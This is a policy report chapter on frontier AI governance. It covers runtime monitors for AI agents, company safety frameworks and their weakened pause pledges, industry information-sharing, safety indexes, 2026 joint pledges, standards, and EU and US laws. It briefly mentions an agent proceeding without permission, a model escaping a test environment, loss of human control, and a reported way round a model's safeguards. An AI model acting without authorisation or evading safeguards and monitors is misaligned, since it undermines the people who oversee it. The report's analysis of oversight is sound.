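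### Agents, and a new record of progress

The Partnership wrote most of its deployment guidance for models that produce text or pictures. An agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools, can do damage before anyone reads its output. In September 2025 the Partnership published *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, with co-authors from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and policy groups. The paper recommends automated monitors that follow an agent's behaviour as it works, and stop it or call in a person when something looks wrong.

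Under the Partnership's guidance, how much monitoring an agent needs depends on how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how much freedom the agent has to choose tools, remember past sessions and plan ahead. An agent that proposes meeting times from a fixed menu needs little monitoring, while one that pays a company's invoices needs far more, because a bank transfer is hard to reverse and the agent may have read the account details from a fraudulent email. A monitor could check the recipient before each payment, watch for odd behaviour while the agent works and look for suspicious patterns across several payments.

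A monitor that pauses a task when the model goes ahead without permission might also catch the fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. But monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. The monitor also has to be sensitive enough to catch the failures that matter without raising so many false alarms that people start approving everything.

In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* (2026), the Partnership on AI found that the software frameworks businesses use to build agents do not consistently produce the records needed to monitor those agents. If a log shows that an agent sent a payment but not where it found the account number, an investigator may be unable to tell fraud from a software error. A common format for these records would be a good subject for a technical standard.

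The Global AI Progress Hub, which the Partnership on AI announced at the UN Dialogue in July 2026, should make it easier to see who acts on this kind of advice. The Partnership also plans to use the Hub to track actions that follow from international summits. People from several sectors will help guide the method of the accompanying annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*. Neither project is a technical standard, although the Partnership presents the two as a "global standard" for assessing AI systems.

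The early contributors that the Partnership named were BBC StoryWorks, a media business, and a series on AI for middle powers run by New America, an American think tank. Neither organization develops frontier models. The hub will be more useful for safety review if the large developers submit records of incidents and of releases they delayed. They have no duty to do this, or to follow the deployment guidance or the advice on agents.

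The annual report could still put pressure on developers by naming those that submit nothing, but the effect might be limited. Results from the Transparency Index suggest that large companies are willing to disclose enough to stay off the bottom of a public ranking, but not much more.

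## Company safety frameworks, joint pledges and the Frontier Model Forum

The Partnership's guidance leaves each developer to decide when to hold a model back. Since 2023, many large developers have published policies explaining how they intend to decide. Each policy, known as a frontier safety framework, lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies wrote their frameworks separately, but they have also made joint promises to governments, and some founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to work on the technical details together.

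### From a named danger to a stopped release

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed company safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. To write its own, Alder, the invented developer from earlier sections, would start by naming a danger and describing how its model could cause it, for example by guiding someone with little training through the production of a known biological weapon. Most companies' frameworks cover this danger, along with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

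Alder then sets a capability threshold. It cannot reliably estimate the chance of an attack, so it chooses an ability that would make one much easier and tests whether the model has it. The testers have to bring out everything the model can do, which is called capability elicitation. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain a lot of information about them, and an attacker may have months to get past the refusals. Alder's testers should therefore test a version that does not refuse, give it useful tools and make many attempts. If they do this badly, the model will appear to be below the threshold and none of the later steps will apply.

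If the model crosses the threshold, Alder must add safeguards. Some, such as filters on dangerous answers and checks on who is asking, limit what customers can do. Others protect the model's weights from theft, because a thief could run a stolen copy without filters.

The last part is a condition for stopping. OpenAI, for example, promises not to release a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. The second promise matters because a sufficiently dangerous model could cause harm before release if it were stolen or escaped from a test environment.

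### One danger in three frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the companies' policies as they stood in December 2025. The table compares how three of the companies treated AI help with biological or chemical weapons.

| Company | Help that crosses the threshold | Baseline for comparison | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Meaningful help that enables people with a basic technical background to create a known threat | The tools available in 2021 | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
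| Google DeepMind ("uplift level 1") | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI | A governance body must accept a safety case before general release |
| Meta ("critical") | Help that would "uniquely enable" a scenario leading to catastrophe, such as a small unskilled group completing complex laboratory work | What attackers could do without this model | Meta stops development if it cannot reduce the risk |

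Suppose a science graduate could make a known pathogen with the help of Alder's model but could not have done so with a search engine in 2021. Under OpenAI's wording, that would cross the threshold. Under Google DeepMind's wording, Alder would also have to estimate how much extra harm to expect, which depends on how many such graduates would try and how far they would get. Under Meta's wording, Alder could point out that its rival Birch already sells a model that gives the same help, so Alder's model does not "uniquely" enable anything.

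The choice of baseline therefore matters as much as the description of the attacker. OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose fixed baselines, which prevent the "boiling frog" problem of many small increases in risk. Meta's wording guards against it less well. With a fixed baseline, however, almost any capable model will eventually beat the tools of 2021, and the threshold will then no longer separate one model from another.

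Microsoft and OpenAI both use the label "Critical", but they define it differently. Microsoft's definition includes any model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and use a known weapon. OpenAI would rate similar help for a novice as "High". It reserves "Critical" for models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. A regulator who compared the ratings without reading the definitions could easily conclude that Microsoft's model was more dangerous.

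### What twelve companies had in common

METR counted twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, the Korean company Naver, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. METR looked for nine elements in each framework.

| Element | Companies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 | None |
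| Some form of accountability | 12 | None |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| A timetable for evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

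Six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The others were more likely to commit to safeguards than to say when they would stop. The missing commitments on elicitation are also serious, because a threshold is of little use if the company has not promised to test thoroughly enough to tell whether a model has crossed it.

The companies also disagreed about which dangers belong in a framework. Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, focused on problems its customers might meet sooner, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. Cohere's choice is reasonable if its models are well behind the frontier, but it makes its framework hard to compare with Anthropic's.

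METR checked only whether a policy included each element, which is a much easier test to pass than one of quality. For accountability, a company needed only to say that it intended to set up some kind of oversight. xAI described numerical thresholds that it "may utilize", wording that commits it to very little. METR also has some interest in the success of an idea it proposed. But it quotes the policies at length, so readers can check its judgments, and its count is good evidence that a common outline exists. Alder and Birch could follow that outline and still choose different thresholds, as the wording on biological weapons shows.

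### What the companies promised in Seoul

Much of this common outline comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Each company promised to assess its models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

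The signatories came from several regions, which is unusual for an AI safety agreement. They included Zhipu AI of China (now Z.ai), Samsung, Mistral of France and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, along with the large American developers. Magic, NVIDIA and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

Ten months after the deadline, METR recognised frameworks from twelve companies, all of them among the 20 signatories. IBM was not one of the twelve, but it later came first in Stanford's transparency index, so a company can evidently be open about its training data without publishing a policy on when it would stop. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish full frameworks.

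Fewer companies delivered the substance of the pledge. Nine of the 20 had, by METR's count, published capability thresholds, and only six had set conditions for stopping both release and development. Even nine may be too high, because the companies had promised thresholds for risk, and capability thresholds are an imperfect substitute.

No organisation was responsible for checking the frameworks, and a company that missed the deadline faced no penalty. Even so, a dozen companies published rules they could have kept private. Several did so shortly before the Paris summit, so the public deadline probably had some effect. Lawmakers have since used the idea, and California and the European Union now impose related duties on some developers.

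### Promises that became conditional

All twelve companies kept the right to change their frameworks, and the largest have used it to loosen their promises about stopping. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it would handle that danger through its rules for users and for model behaviour. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

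Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its safety framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because one company's precautions would do little for society if the rest took none.

Anthropic made the most visible retreat. Its earlier policies required it to pause if a model became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. It separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also promised more regular public reporting on risk.

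In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

Anthropic has a serious argument for making its pledge conditional. A promise that executives would break under pressure gives the public false comfort, so an honest conditional promise may be better. Stopping alone might also achieve little if a competitor could release a similar model a month later. But the original pledge was meant for times when stopping would be expensive. If two companies each promise to stop unless the other goes ahead, both can keep going and blame each other. The condition also moves the decision from test results, which reviewers can examine, to a judgment about competitors, which executives will make under commercial pressure.

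The same companies became more willing in 2026 to discuss a collective pause. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause. The institute points out that each would act only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms others could verify. None of the proposals defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

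A company that loosens its safety framework doesn't necessarily become less careful. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra under its loosened framework, for faults that its capability thresholds did not cover. But outsiders can hold a company to its written commitments, and the four largest American developers now commit to less in writing than they did before.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, bringing it to six members. Only companies that develop and deploy frontier models can join. The founders promised to consult governments, academics and civil society groups. As a non-member, a group like the American Civil Liberties Union can comment on the Forum's work but has no vote on it.

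The Forum's staff write short issue briefs and longer technical reports with experts from the member companies. These documents cover practical questions that the frameworks leave open, such as how to set a capability threshold based on a feared attack, how to run a biological safety test, and what each kind of test can and cannot establish. The Forum has also published a report on third-party assessments. All of these publications recommend best practices, which members are not required to follow.

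In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, attempts to misuse the models, and worrying new capabilities. For example, if Anthropic discovers that a certain phrasing gets questions about biological weapons past its filters, the same phrasing may work on OpenAI's models. Anthropic can warn OpenAI through the Forum without making the phrasing public.

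The Partnership on AI could not easily share sensitive testing methods because its membership is large and varied. It would be reckless to send every member a working method for getting weapons advice out of a chatbot. A small group of specialists, such as the Frontier Model Forum, can also agree on technical details more quickly. The Partnership's deployment guidance tells developers to run safety evaluations, while the Forum can discuss how many attempts testers should make and whether they have the right tools.

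The Forum's members are all companies that sell AI models, so it has no campaigners or trade unionists to object, as they can in the Partnership, that a standard ignores discrimination or lost jobs. This may be one reason the Forum's work concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and other extreme risks that governments also worry about. Its information-sharing agreement is also hard to judge from outside, because the public cannot see how many warnings members have exchanged or how they responded.

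Five of the Forum's six members, all but Amazon, are among the six companies whose safety frameworks contain all nine of METR's elements. The Forum's discussions may have helped them converge, or the companies may have formed the Forum because they already thought alike. Its four founders had all signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House a few days before announcing it. Most of the Forum's members also had staff working on the Partnership's deployment guidance, though the discussions at the two organisations were very different.

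Neither organisation publicly grades its members' frameworks. Three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, planned a separate standards body in 2026.

### Grading by an advocacy group

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has tried to fill this gap with its AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents and test results, and from a questionnaire that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

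| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Previous grade, winter 2025 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

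Reviewers gave every company a D+ or lower for existential safety, which covers its plans for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. In xAI's framework, they found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. From Google DeepMind's, they could not tell which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They told Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones and to reverse its retreat on pausing. These criticisms are more useful than the grades because a company could act on them.

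The obvious objection is that an advocacy group set the criteria. Companies earn credit on one indicator for answering the institute's own questionnaire, and on another for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company working towards superintelligence can hardly sign that statement without giving up its main project, however carefully it tests its models. A further indicator covers companies' positions on AI safety regulation, on which the institute campaigns. The panel includes Sneha Revanur, who runs Encode, a youth-led group that lobbies for AI regulation.

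This objection is stronger for small differences in score than for large ones. The three indicators all fall under information sharing, one of six areas, so they cannot plausibly explain the two-point gap between Anthropic and Mistral. But OpenAI missed the 2.3 points it needed to keep its C+ by 0.02, and xAI, which had not answered the questionnaire, missed a D- by 0.05. A slightly different choice of indicators could have changed either grade.

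The grades also reflect both a company's conduct and the regulation it operates under. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published safety frameworks, but each still received a D- in that category, largely because Chinese regulation already imposes some duties on them. xAI, which had published a framework, scored only slightly higher.

In the index's favour, the institute publishes its evidence and the reviewers' main criticisms, and it keeps most indicators the same from one edition to the next. The panel includes academics such as Robert Trager of Oxford, who advises both governments and companies. An industry body would have an incentive to grade leniently, and no neutral organisation has produced a comparison this broad. The index is a reasonable guide to which companies have done most, but its grades do not certify that a model is safe to release, and developers do not have to act on them.

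### New pledges in late 2026

Between September and December 2026, the leading companies took part in three more joint statements. The table sets them beside the Seoul commitments.

| Pledge | Who wrote it | Who accepted it | What it requires of a review | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Governments and companies | 20 companies | Risk thresholds, tests and conditions for stopping | No designated body | No penalty |
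| White House accord (September 2026) | The White House and companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | Internal controls and independent evaluation | Outside evaluators and compliance committees | No announced penalty |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Governments, companies and researchers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and others, with several governments | Disclosure of risks, and outside evaluation "where appropriate" | National authorities, in principle | No stated penalty |
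| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | The Ditchley Foundation, with participants | No published list of signatories | No specific test or evidence | Nobody | No penalty |

The Dumfries House Principles are the least demanding. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his Scottish estate, in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, developed the text with them in confidence. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants and says the aim was not "to prescribe a regulatory system".

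The ten principles include prudence at the frontier, fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, and AI that is "safe, honest, and transparent by design", according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) reports a firmer rule, that only a person may decide to take a life, find someone guilty, or withhold care or liberty. A hospital's reviewers could apply that rule by asking whether a doctor can overrule the software, but it doesn't help Alder's reviewers with a virology score of 0.81.

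It is unclear who has agreed to the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, while Faisal writes that the document has no list of signatories. Helping to draft a text is a weaker commitment than signing it, and a company accused of breaking the principles could argue that it only helped draft them.

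Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also sat on the AI Safety Index panel, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies could not go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. Thesis9 argues that campaigners can at least quote the principles back at a company that ignores them. Campaigners have been able to do the same with the Partnership's tenets for years, with little sign that it changes what developers release.

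The Paris Call has much more to do with safety review. It came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI of Japan and Synthesia). It describes the statement as open to further endorsements. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks.

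Developers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to set up ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. That would cover a stage that many company review boards miss. Governments, researchers and developers agreed to build a common evaluation framework, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a public collection of test methods and results. If they do, an outsider could then compare Alder's biological tests with Birch's.

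The wording on outside review is much more cautious. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives a chosen tester two weeks with each model could therefore carry on as before. The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, but this has little effect in a country whose authorities have recognised none. The declaration has no deadlines and sets no common limit on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it is too weak.

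The American accord came first. Six companies signed it at the White House on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The administration called the commitments "morally binding", meaning that no law enforces them. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and "robust internal controls". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, describes the accord as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

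Google and Meta were among the six that signed in Washington, and Microsoft signed in Paris, but only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both pledges. They also signed the Seoul commitments, so a reviewer at either company now has three joint pledges to follow in addition to the company's own framework. None of the three sets a score that a model must not exceed.

LaCasse reports that under the White House accord, the companies must set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody has announced what will happen to a company that misses these deadlines. Outsiders will be able to check whether a committee exists more easily than whether a developer has been prudent.

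## Formal standards and laws that set review duties

Formal standards and laws are harder for companies to escape than joint pledges or their own safety frameworks. A company risks little more than embarrassment if it breaks one of the joint pledges of 2026, and it can rewrite its own framework if it finds the rules inconvenient. But it cannot change an international standard alone, and a regulator can fine it for breaking a law. Standards bodies have still let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, and so far most lawmakers have done the same.

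### How standards bodies reach agreement

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. Its members are national delegations with one vote each. If the British delegation wants a standard on testing models for biological risk, the members first vote on whether to start. Experts from interested countries then write a draft, the delegations comment, and the experts revise it until most objections have stopped. National bodies have twelve weeks to vote on a near-final text, which needs support from two-thirds of the committee's participating members. The process usually takes about three years.

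*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) lists other sources of delay. SC 42 doesn't set its own agenda, so it starts new work only when a member proposes it. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they can start sooner. ISO and IEC also raise money by selling their standards, so campaigners and small developers have to pay to read most of them.

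A three-year project that finished today would have begun in late 2023, when the leading products were chatbots that could do little on their own. Europe's standards organisations have struggled with the pace too. In 2023 the European Commission asked them to write standards to support the EU's AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline.

The slow process produces a text that dozens of countries have accepted, which is hard to dismiss as one company's preference. The same paper suggests dividing the work to save time. Governments with similar attitudes to risk could agree on safety thresholds through their AI safety institutes, and the United States and China could start with plans for responding to incidents. This would probably be quicker, but Brazil and Egypt, which are members of SC 42, would have no vote on thresholds for models their citizens use.

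### What the standards require of a review

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers the policies and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI work. To be certified, Alder, the invented developer from earlier sections, would have to assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat those risks, and consider the systems' effects on people and society. It would also have to keep records, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An outside auditor checks that these routines exist and that staff follow them, but does not certify any particular model.

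ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on managing AI risk, adapted from the general standard ISO 31000. It gives more detail about the review itself. Before testing, Alder should decide how to measure the likelihood and consequences of harm, and how to treat several risks that occur together. It should then look broadly for risks, including those from its data and working practices, and study public information about comparable products. The later steps, from analysis to a recorded decision, are the same as in any full review.

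The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, is free and offers no certificate. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Alder should write down its risk tolerance, test the model before release and regularly afterwards, and involve assessors who did not build it. Someone must then decide explicitly whether the project should go ahead.

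None of the three sets a maximum level of risk. Alder and its rival Birch could reach opposite verdicts on the same virology score and both hold a valid 42001 certificate. An auditor could fault Birch for having no criterion or for ignoring its own, but not simply for choosing a looser one than Alder's.

Standards define "risk" differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while the standard for medical devices defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The ISO 31000 definition can cover a missed sales target as well as a pandemic. A developer that used it would have to make public safety one of its objectives. Otherwise, even a thorough review could deal mainly with risks to the developer's own business.

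### Company frameworks beside the standards

In *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (October 2025), Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues compared these standards with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. The researchers, led from Oxford, found that the standards and the frameworks each filled gaps in the other.

A company's framework usually starts with a short list of catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, whereas a reviewer following ISO 31000 has to look for risks that nobody has listed yet and acknowledge the limits of the evidence. The standards also require top managers to be accountable for risk, a separate body to oversee them, and enough money and staff for the work. Most of the five frameworks were vague about resources or did not mention them.

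The largest gap is in translating test scores into risk. Under the standards, analysts should turn findings into estimates of likelihood or severity. The companies instead rely on capability thresholds and seldom explain why they chose them. As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether one company's top tier for biological weapons represents the same danger as its top tier for automated AI research.

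The frameworks address the particular features of AI better than risk management standards do. Some companies run a first test that takes few resources, then a deeper one if the result looks worrying. Some give the model extra tools during testing. Several frameworks provide for incident reports and outside testing. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover incident reporting, and risk management standards rarely include outside testing.

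Ziosi and colleagues conclude that future standards should combine the two. The documents they compared support this conclusion, but a company may justify its thresholds carefully in files it never publishes. Several of the researchers also work for standards organisations, so they had some reason to favour standards.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Independent experts, with comments from developers, campaigners and academics, wrote a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. They published a first draft in November 2024 and the final version in July 2025, much faster than SC 42 could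 have.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta therefore has to show regulators in another way that it complies with the Act.

Under the safety chapter, Alder would have to assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It would judge them against its own risk tiers and send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model was safe enough to sell. A company framework involves the same steps, but without a regulator reviewing the results.

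Alder would also need qualified independent evaluators to test the model. It could skip this step if the model were at least as safe as one that had already passed a full assessment, or if it searched early and found no one suitable. The second exception is understandable while good evaluators are scarce, but it gives a reluctant company a reason not to search hard.

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. By late 2026 the Commission had been able to demand information and impose fines for only four months.

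The Partnership on AI had tried to influence the code while the experts were still drafting it. Its *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* drew three suggestions from the organization's own guidance on releasing models: policymakers should expect to revise the rules, fit them to the type of model and release, and give duties to the businesses that adapt, host and build on models.

The code matches the first suggestion, since the Act directs the AI Office to encourage revisions as standards emerge. It partly matches the second. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and requires less of developers whose models are similar to ones known to be safe, but it has no separate lists for open, restricted and internal release. The code does not match the third suggestion. It binds model developers, and a business that adapts a model takes on their duties only if it changes the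 model substantially. The code gives hosting sites no role comparable to the one the Partnership proposed.

Even the matches are weak evidence of influence. Many organisations sent the drafters advice, and hardly anyone recommends rules that can never change.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies on companies' own frameworks. Since January 2026, it has applied to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The main duty, as the Governor of California (2025) summarised it, is for large developers to publish a framework describing how they have incorporated national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

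Alder must also follow the framework it publishes, so a best practice can become a legal duty. If Alder writes in its framework that it will give outside researchers time to test each frontier model, as the Partnership recommends, and then fails to do so, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. Alder had no obligation to follow the Partnership's advice before it made that promise.

The drawback is that a specific promise creates more legal risk than a vague one, so Alder's lawyers might well advise it to replace "we will commission outside tests" with "we may consider outside input". Alder can also loosen its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California's law would therefore not have stopped companies from retreating from their pledges to pause, but it would have required them to publish their reasons.

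*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence. The companies know the most about their models, so the state lets them design their own precautions, makes them disclose the results, and checks the claims. The report acknowledges that much depends on choices California is still making, such as how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports deserve attention first. Some contributors know the subject well but also have a stake in it, having since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports.

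New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois lawmakers passed a comparable bill, SB 315, in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* cites the three measures as evidence of a consensus that Congress should adopt nationally. One reason the measures are so similar is that they let companies like OpenAI decide what level of risk is acceptable, which is the disputed question.

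| Rule | Who wrote it | Whom it binds | What it requires of a review | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | National delegations | Organisations that choose it | Risk and impact assessments, records, internal audit | Certification auditors | Loss of the certificate |
| NIST framework | NIST, after public comment | Nobody | A stated risk tolerance, tests and a decision to proceed | Nobody | Nothing |
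| EU AI Act and code | EU lawmakers, then independent experts | Developers selling in the EU; the code binds signatories | Risk tiers, outside evaluation and a report to the AI Office | The AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | State lawmakers | Large frontier developers | A published framework; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
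| New York's RAISE Act | State lawmakers | Large frontier developers | A published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The largest European fine for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would be about $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. A California penalty would hurt such a company mostly through bad publicity.

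### Washington's unpublished rules

President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June 2026, told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework for early government access to AI models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

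Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version. In practice, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone until 1 July. According to *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, the controls were apparently triggered when Amazon reported a way round the model's safeguards. Transformer called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and came after customers had begun using the model.

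OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 at the time. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July. In August it reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to a "de facto" licensing system. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), written for the legal publication Lawfare, points out that the public does not know which models the system covers or who may read it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives Conner's full reasoning. No single step created a licence, but a company that has watched the government remove a rival's product will hardly feel free to refuse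 a request. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have had a legitimate security purpose, but objects to a president deciding in secret, especially one whose administration was already fighting Anthropic in court.

Conner's description of "licensing" fits how releases worked that summer for the few American companies at the frontier, even if a lawyer would avoid the term. No statute requires a developer to apply for permission, and OpenAI agreed to the delay. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would quickly block a permit system with no basis in legislation. But the government used export law to stop Anthropic, so it did not need a permit system.

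The arrangement is of little use to anyone else as a standard for safety review. Alder can work out from the European code what evidence to collect, but it cannot prepare for a test whose criteria are secret. Universities and auditors cannot learn from the government's decisions either. The campaign group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework also omits open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it does not cover downloadable Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

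### The proposals of late 2026

California and Congress have both proposed stronger rules while the White House's separate plan for a standards body is stalled. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to work on new safety measures, including a "kill switch". Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

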